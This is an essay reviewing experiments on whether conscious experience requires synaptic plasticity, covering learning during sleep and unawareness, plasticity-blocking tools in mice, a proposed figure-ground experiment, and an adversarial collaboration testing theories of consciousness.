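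In *Implicit Vocabulary Learning during Sleep Is Bound to Slow-Wave Peaks*, Züst, Ruch and colleagues (2019) played made-up foreign words paired with translations to people in deep sleep, when cortical activity rises and falls in slow waves. After waking, the participants guessed whether each foreign word named something larger or smaller than a shoebox. They did better than chance if the second word of the pair had repeatedly been played at the peak of a wave.

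However, Sanders and colleagues point out that dreams show consciousness is common in sleep as well as under anaesthesia. Someone in either experiment might have dreamed of a smell or a voice and then forgotten it. To rule this out, the experimenters would have had to wake people just after the sounds and ask what they had been experiencing, which would have interrupted the learning.

Unresponsive patients raise the same problem. In *Classical Conditioning in the Vegetative and Minimally Conscious State*, Bekinschtein, Shalom and colleagues (2009) studied patients who could not report any awareness. They played one tone shortly before a puff of air to the eye, and a control tone with no puff after it. Some patients began to tense the muscles around the eye before the puff arrived, and did so more after the first tone than after the control tone. Healthy volunteers under propofol did not learn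 the association.

Bekinschtein and colleagues took the learning as a sign that some patients might be partly conscious. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) provides independent reason to take that possibility seriously. The researchers recorded patients' brain activity while asking them to imagine actions such as playing tennis. Of 241 patients who showed no outward response to commands, 60 appeared to follow the instructions. So a patient who learns to expect a puff of air may be learning without consciousness, or may be conscious but unable to show it.

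### Whether learning across a gap needs awareness

Bekinschtein and colleagues chose their task because of an older dispute about conditioning. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, whereas in trace conditioning the tone stops and a silent gap follows, so the brain has to retain some trace of the tone until the puff. People with hippocampal damage usually learn delay conditioning normally but have trouble with trace conditioning.

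Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, had volunteers watch a silent film while one sound predicted a puff of air and another did not. Afterwards the volunteers answered true-or-false questions about how the sounds and puffs were related. When the sound overlapped with the puff, people learned to blink whether or not they had noticed the relationship. When a gap of up to a second separated the two, only those who had noticed it learned. Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning, the kind with a gap, requires awareness.

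Lovibond and Shanks (2002) criticised this kind of evidence in *The Role of Awareness in Pavlovian Conditioning*. They doubted that even delay conditioning occurs without awareness, because a questionnaire at the end of a session can miss something a person noticed briefly and then forgot. It is also unclear whether awareness produces the conditioning or results from it, since people who noticed themselves blinking before each puff might have worked out the relationship from that.

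Other results suggest that trace conditioning needs less awareness than Clark and Squire thought. The tones and smells in the sleep experiment were also separated in time, and the sleepers still learned. *Olfactory Trace Conditioning in Drosophila* (Galili et al., 2011) reports that fruit flies can associate a smell with an electric shock delivered several seconds after the smell has gone. Anyone who uses trace conditioning as a test for consciousness has to either accept that flies and sleepers are probably conscious or explain why their learning is of a different kind.

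"Awareness" in this dispute means knowing that the sound predicts the puff. The volunteers who failed to learn presumably still heard the sounds and felt the puffs. They did not know that one predicted the other, so the experiment does not compare people who had an experience with people who had none.

If Clark and Squire are right, some learning requires awareness. That would support Lamme's conclusion that we need consciousness to learn, but not the converse claim that experience requires plasticity.

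### Learning from stimuli that people do not see

Vision provides a closer test of Lamme's conclusion. In *Perceptual Learning without Perception*, Watanabe, Náñez and Sasaki (2001) had participants identify letters in the middle of a screen while dots moved in the background. Only 5 per cent of the dots moved in the same direction, too few for participants to tell the display from random motion. After many sessions, participants were better at detecting motion in that direction when more of the dots moved together.

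These viewers could still see the dots, though not their shared direction. Seitz, Kim and Watanabe (2009) hid the whole stimulus in *Rewards Evoke Learning of Unconsciously Processed Visual Stimuli in Adult Humans*. They showed striped patterns to one eye and bright, rapidly changing images to the other, which kept the viewers from seeing the stripes. The viewers, who had gone without food and water, received a drop of water when the stripes had one particular orientation. They later became better at identifying that orientation, but only with the eye that had been shown the stripes.

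Signals from the two eyes combine early in the visual cortex, so learning that affects only one eye probably took place at or near the first cortical area. The experiment is therefore evidence that a stimulus people did not see caused plasticity in a circuit that contributes to seeing.

Lamme and his colleagues obtained a different result in *Does Perceptual Learning Require Consciousness or Attention?* (Meuwese, Post et al., 2013). They showed people textured figures on a background. Some people could not report the figures because a mask followed them, and others because they were attending to something else. A day later, people showed signs of learning from the unattended figures but not from the masked ones. In Lamme's terms, the people who were attending to something else had experienced the figures without access, and this was enough for learning.

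The two results are compatible if recurrent processing only makes plasticity more likely. Meuwese, Post and colleagues used one session of exposure, while Seitz and colleagues used many and added a reward, which could have made up for a weak signal.

### Whether only some kinds of plasticity count

Learning without experience shows at most that plasticity is not *sufficient* for experience, which Hoel and Jura already accept. Flohr can reply that the potentiation in the anaesthetised rabbit did not build an assembly that represented the animal's own state. And if consciousness depends on coordination across many brain regions, as the Baylor team suggests, a single region could learn unconsciously.

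One can reasonably reply that only certain kinds of plasticity, or plasticity in certain circuits, are necessary for experience. Similarly, breathing requires muscles to contract, even though a leg muscle can contract without producing a breath. But theorists must be able to identify the relevant plasticity independently of whether experience occurs. Otherwise they could dismiss every case of unconscious learning as involving the wrong kind, and explain experience in every case of amnesia by assuming hidden changes of the right kind.

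Lasting synaptic change in the hippocampus is neither necessary nor sufficient for experience in general. H.M. had experiences after losing most of his hippocampus, and long-term potentiation can occur in the hippocampus of an anaesthetised rabbit or in a slice of tissue from it. Such change may still contribute to some experiences, such as vividly remembering a past event.

If the viewers really had no experience of the stripes, lasting change in the early visual cortex isn't sufficient for experience, but no patient has shown that people can see without it. A defender could require the change to occur in higher visual areas as well, or to result from feedback. Lamme's account of how recurrence triggers plasticity would give a reason to require feedback beyond avoiding apparent counterexamples.

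Neither amnesia nor the learning experiments test the rapid Hebbian change in the cortex that Flohr's theory needs. Amnesia leaves this change intact as far as anyone can tell, and the learning experiments detect changes that last for minutes or days. Nobody has measured the rapid change in someone looking at a face, so there is no known case of an experience that occurred without it.

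## Experiments that could separate plasticity from recurrence

One experiment would stop the relevant synapses from changing while signals kept travelling back and forth between visual areas. If a viewer shown a face still saw it, experience would not need those changes. The opposite experiment would cut the feedback and let synapses go on changing. If the viewer then saw nothing, plasticity without feedback would not be enough for experience.

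The experimenter would also have to check that each manipulation did only what it was meant to do. When plasticity is blocked, the synapses must stay the same, and neurons must still fire normally late in the response, when feedback arrives. NMDA blockers fail the second requirement because they remove a current as well as plasticity. The viewer should respond while the picture is still on the screen, because blocking plasticity will probably damage her memory of it.

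Researchers can remove feedback more easily than plasticity. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes recordings from V1 in monkeys that viewed a square made of slanted lines. The neurons responded to the slant after about 40 milliseconds, to the square's edges about 40 milliseconds later, and to the whole square after another 40. When researchers removed the higher visual areas, the neurons lost only the response to the whole square. But the response to edges may still have depended on sideways signals within V1, which are also recurrent.

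### Tests that theorists have proposed

Lamme's test of whether learning follows colour or wavelength could produce evidence against his theory, but it does not manipulate recurrence or plasticity. His proposal to cut feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective neurons comes closer to separating the two. If people kept seeing faces for as long as those neurons fired, experience would not need feedback to V1. If the faces disappeared, a plasticity theorist could attribute the loss to the absence of the synaptic changes that feedback would have caused.

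In the debate that Mudrik and colleagues report, the organisers asked each theorist what result might change their mind. For global workspace theory, the answer was evidence that people can experience two incompatible things at once. The challenge listed for Lamme's theory is that it stops treating people's reports as the best evidence of experience, which makes the theory difficult to test but would not refute it.

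Jura proposed measuring how long one stimulus affects the brain's response to the next. Neurons that have just responded to one stimulus are more likely to respond to the next, even if the two are quite different. Suppose the groups of neurons activated by two unrelated stimuli normally overlap by 10 per cent, but by 30 per cent when one stimulus immediately follows the other. If the extra overlap fades with a time constant of 0.1 seconds in visual cortex and 2 seconds in the hippocampus, the total overlap after half a second would be about 10 per cent in visual cortex and 26 per cent in the hippocampus. Jura would infer that a subjective moment lasts longer in the hippocampus.

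If the overlap faded equally fast everywhere, or faster in the hippocampus, that would count against Jura's view. A difference in the predicted direction would support it only weakly because, as he acknowledges, neurons can also stay more excitable for a while without any synapse changing. Researchers would still have to show that people's sense of time changes with the overlap.

Jura (2018), in *A mechanism of synaptic clock underlying subjective time perception*, also predicted that species with longer synaptic traces should have longer cycles of sleep and waking. He argued that animals sleep partly to move information out of synapses whose traces would otherwise fade. The prediction would fail if species that differ greatly in how fast a flicker they can see had similar cycles. Many animals follow the same 24-hour day, which seems to be evidence against the prediction unless Jura counts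 the separate naps that some of them take. Even if the prediction held, the correlation would concern the timing of perception and would not show that experience needs plasticity.

According to Closer To Truth, O'Reilly-Shah expects the brain to separate similar stimuli more sharply where it predicts well and to compress its representations where it predicts poorly. An experimenter could test this by teaching people that two nearly identical shades of green lead to different outcomes. If people became better at telling the shades apart but the brain's responses to them did not separate, the result would count against his prediction. If the responses did separate, the result would support only a role for past learning, since fixed connections could preserve the new arrangement.

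Hoel argues that tests of consciousness must measure learning as well as immediate responses. He suggests that much of the search for the neural basis of consciousness has been testing the wrong thing, and that every experience may have to leave a trace to be an experience. One conscious moment without learning would refute his theory, but a later memory test could not identify such a moment because learning can be latent. Experimenters would have to look for changes in the brain itself, and Hoel would first have to say which changes count as learning.

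### Tools that stop synapses from changing

Three tools, all developed in rodents, come closer to separating plasticity from recurrence than drugs such as ketamine do. Each blocks a different part of the process.

Synaptotagmin 7 is a calcium sensor in the sending neuron's terminal. In *The calcium sensor synaptotagmin 7 is required for synaptic facilitation*, Jackman, Turecek and colleagues (2016) studied mice that lacked the gene for this sensor. At several synapses, including some in the hippocampus and some that carry signals from the cortex to the thalamus, facilitation disappeared. The first spike released a normal amount of glutamate, and calcium lingered as usual, but the second spike no longer released extra glutamate. Facilitation returned when the researchers restored the protein.

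These synapses can still change in other ways. Synaptotagmin 7 also helps terminals replace their vesicles, so losing it can make synaptic depression worse. The mice lack the protein from conception, so their circuits have a lifetime to compensate. *Synaptotagmin-7 is a key factor for bipolar-like behavioral abnormalities in mice* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of these animals showed manic-like behaviour at night and depressive-like behaviour during the day. Neither study tested the mice's vision. It would be surprising if such active animals had no experiences, but their behaviour can't rule that out.

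The second tool acts much faster. *Kinetics of Endogenous CaMKII Required for Synaptic Plasticity Revealed by Optogenetic Kinase Inhibitor* (Murakoshi, Shin and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineered protein that, under blue light, inhibits CaMKII, the kinase essential for long-term potentiation. One or two minutes of light during strong stimulation prevented potentiation. In mice trained to avoid a chamber where they had received a shock, light in the amygdala during training impaired the memory, but light afterwards did not.

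NMDA receptors can still pass current while the light is on, so this tool separates the receptor's two roles better than ketamine does. But CaMKII has many targets, and facilitation does not depend on this pathway. The mice's poor memory shows that they failed to store the event, but they may still have felt the shock.

The third tool holds AMPA receptors in place. During potentiation, receptors move along the neuron's surface into the synapse. A two-armed antibody can bind two receptors at once, linking receptors into clusters that hardly move. *Hippocampal LTP and contextual learning require surface diffusion of AMPA receptors* (Penn, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that linking receptors this way greatly reduced potentiation in slices and in living mice, although the receptors already at the synapse still responded to glutamate. Linking them in the hippocampus also made mice worse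 at learning to fear a place.

Campelo, Augusto and colleagues (2020) used the same method in sensory cortex, which matters more for perception. In *AMPAR-Dependent Synaptic Plasticity Initiates Cortical Remapping and Adaptive Behaviors during Sensory Experience*, they trimmed all but one of each mouse's whiskers. The mice at first did badly on tasks that required whiskers, then improved as the cortex adjusted. Linking the receptors interfered with the early part of this recovery. The experiment shows that plasticity in sensory cortex helps animals adapt to new sensory input, but we cannot tell from it whether touching something with the remaining whisker felt any different.

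Linking AMPA receptors disturbs some of the signals it is supposed to leave intact, which matters for any experiment on perception. Heine, Groc and colleagues (2008), in *Surface Mobility of Postsynaptic AMPARs Tunes Synaptic Transmission*, found that freely moving receptors help synapses recover from depression within tens of milliseconds, because fresh receptors replace ones that have temporarily stopped responding. Linked receptors cannot swap positions, so synapses transmit rapid bursts less well.

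### Judging experience in an animal

These tools require genetic changes or injections into the brain, so for now researchers can use them only in animals. Mice can't describe what they see, so they have to show it by licking a spout or turning a wheel, and a correct response does not prove that they had an experience.

One improvement is to let the animal indicate that it saw nothing. Cowey and Stoerig (1995), in *Blindsight in monkeys*, tested monkeys that had lost V1 on one side. They could reach accurately for lights in the affected half of their visual field, but when also given a response that meant "no light", they chose it for those same lights. This resembles blindsight in people.

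An animal may report fewer stimuli because it sees less or because it has become more cautious about reporting them. Suppose a mouse reports a figure on 80 per cent of trials that contain one and 20 per cent of trials that do not. Its sensitivity, *d*′, is about 1.7. If blocking plasticity makes the mouse more cautious, these rates might fall to 60 and 8 per cent, but *d*′ would still be about 1.7. If they were 50 and 20 per cent instead, *d*′ would be about 0.8, a real loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity is not quite a measure of experience either, since people with blindsight can have some sensitivity to stimuli they deny seeing.

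Researchers have also developed measures that require no report. In *Binocular Rivalry: Frontal Activity Relates to Introspection and Action But Not to Perception*, Frässle, Sommer and colleagues (2014) used eye movements and pupil size to infer which of two pictures people were seeing. Much of the frontal activity that accompanied a switch between pictures disappeared when people did not have to report the switch. With such measures, researchers can avoid confusing experience with the act of reporting, although people may still notice the switches and think about them.

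Pupil size and eye movements are easy to record in mice. Researchers trust these signals as signs of experience in people because they agree with what the same people report at other times, but mice can't give verbal reports. Both signals can also change reflexively, without experience. A no-report measure in an animal is therefore most useful when it agrees with a trained response.

### A figure-ground experiment in mice

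The figure-ground task is a good choice because it depends on recurrent signals. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse* reports that mice can detect and locate a figure whose lines slant differently from those in the background. When Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues used light to silence V1 after its first response, the mice had trouble telling figures from the background (*The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, 2021). Silencing higher visual areas also weakened the figure-ground signal in V1.

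An experimenter could combine this task with linked AMPA receptors. The mice would first learn, with normal plasticity, to lick the left or right spout according to where the figure appears, and to lick neither if there is no figure. The textures should change often, because a mouse that had memorised them might do well without seeing a figure stand out. In *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, mice that had to find figures from their motion memorised the textures instead, while primates could use the motion whatever the texture.

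After training, the experimenter injects the two-armed antibody into the visual cortex of one hemisphere. The other hemisphere receives single-armed fragments, which bind to receptors without linking them. Each hemisphere mainly processes the opposite side of the visual field, so the experimenter can test the same mouse with and without the block by changing the side on which a figure appears. Half the mice should receive the treatments in the opposite hemispheres, in case they prefer one spout.

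The injection has to cover higher visual areas as well as V1. AMPA receptors are on the receiving neuron, so linking them in V1 would affect feedback synapses that end there but not the synapses through which V1 drives higher areas. To check that potentiation is blocked, the experimenter stimulates incoming fibres strongly enough to cause it in the control hemisphere and confirms that responses in the treated hemisphere do not grow. This check should come after the visual task because the stimulation could alter the circuit.

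During the task, electrodes record V1's first response and its later figure-ground signal. The figure stays on the screen until the mouse responds, so the answer depends as little as possible on memory. On some trials, light silences V1 after its first response, as in the experiment by Kirchberger and colleagues. The experimenter can then compare the effects of losing plasticity and losing recurrent processing in the same animals.

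Silencing the later activity would also prevent some Hebbian change, because the neurons would stop firing. But if the mice did well with potentiation blocked and badly with the later activity silenced, the loss of potentiation could not explain their failure, because they would have already managed without it.

The table gives each position's most natural prediction, assuming that mice have visual experiences.

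| Position | Potentiation blocked, figure-ground signal normal | Later V1 activity silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Lamme | The mouse sees the figure but learns less from it | It does not see the figure |
| Global workspace theory | It sees the figure if ignition still occurs | It does not see the figure if silencing prevents ignition |
| Integrated information theory | It sees the figure, perhaps slightly differently | Its experience changes, because disabled neurons no longer contribute |
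| Flohr | It does not see the figure, if the block also stops fast Hebbian change | It does not see the figure if the assembly fails to form |
| Jura | It probably sees the figure, because shorter traces remain | Unclear, because the first response leaves traces |
| O'Reilly-Shah | Its experience changes or disappears, if the block stops the plasticity that matters | Its experience changes or disappears |
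| Hoel | It has no experience, if nothing else that matters is learning | Unclear, because he does not require recurrence |
| Cleeremans | It sees the figure if it has already learned the necessary redescriptions | Unclear |

Several rows depend on an "if", which is as much a weakness of the theories as of the experiment. Unless Flohr's defenders say in advance how quickly the relevant synapses must change, and O'Reilly-Shah and Hoel say where the changes must occur, they could explain away normal performance by pointing to plasticity that the antibody missed.

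Normal performance with a normal figure-ground signal would still be good evidence that mice can do the task without long-term potentiation in the treated areas, but weaker evidence that they *see* the figure without it. If the neurons fire normally, the mouse should lick the correct spout whatever it experiences, as with the imaginary drug that locks every synapse. The same test in mice without synaptotagmin 7, preferably with the gene switched off only in adulthood, could address facilitation. Short-term Hebbian potentiation would be harder to exclude, because it is unclear whether any of the three tools stops it.

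If performance and the figure-ground signal both declined, disturbed transmission would be the obvious explanation, especially since linked receptors slow recovery from synaptic depression. If the mouse licked neither spout while V1 and the higher visual areas responded normally to the figure, that would suggest that synaptic change contributes something beyond its effect on visual signals. Before accepting this, the experimenter would have to show that the injection had not disrupted the route from visual cortex to the areas that control licking.

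The trials with V1 silenced are also hard to interpret. According to *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination*, rodents can do some simple visual tasks without visual cortex, and although mice need it to discriminate between stimuli, its first spikes can be enough. Some correct responses may therefore reflect the feedforward sweep alone. Silencing the higher areas instead would not isolate feedback, because they also pass visual information onwards. In *Performance in even a simple perceptual task* (Goldbach, Akitake and colleagues, 2021), mice needed these areas even to detect a change in contrast, although V1 already contained much of the necessary information.

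### Agreeing on predictions in advance

A result is harder to explain away if theorists agree beforehand on what it would mean. Proponents of integrated information theory and global workspace theory did this in an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design an experiment together and neutral researchers carry it out. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

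The consortium showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. People responded only to particular targets, so researchers could also study the brain's response to images nobody had to report. They measured brain activity with brain scans, magnetic recordings from outside the head and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

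The theories differed on where the brain represents a picture, for how long, and which areas exchange signals. Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back of the cortex to represent the picture and stay synchronised for as long as it was visible. Workspace theorists expected the prefrontal cortex to ignite when the picture appeared and again when it vanished, since the viewer's experience changes at both moments.

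The results partly supported each theory. Activity in visual areas lasted about as long as the picture, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation it also predicted. The prefrontal cortex carried information about the kind of picture people were seeing, as workspace theory predicted, but it carried little about some other details and generally did not ignite when the picture vanished.

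The agreement was useful because both sides had accepted in advance that these failures would count as evidence. Mudrik and colleagues cite a study that found that researchers' choice of methods predicts which theory an experiment will support, regardless of its results. That bias is less likely when rivals choose the methods together.

The collaboration did not settle which theory was right. Its predictions depended on assumptions about anatomy and timing as well as on the theories, so a proponent could give up an assumption and keep the theory. Every picture was easy to see, so the experiment did not compare seen pictures with unseen ones. After the consortium announced its first results in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Hoel counts the collaboration as a failure and says he knows of no theory that experiments have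 ruled out. He is too harsh on the experiment, which did contradict specific predictions, but he describes the wider dispute fairly.

Neither theory requires ongoing synaptic change, so the collaboration did not test the role of plasticity. A similar agreement for the mouse experiment would have to specify which synapses matter, how quickly they must change, how complete the block must be, and how much the figure-ground signal could vary and still count as normal. Lamme could easily accept most of these terms, since he expects the mouse to keep seeing the figure. The plasticity theorists would have to commit to details their theories currently leave open.
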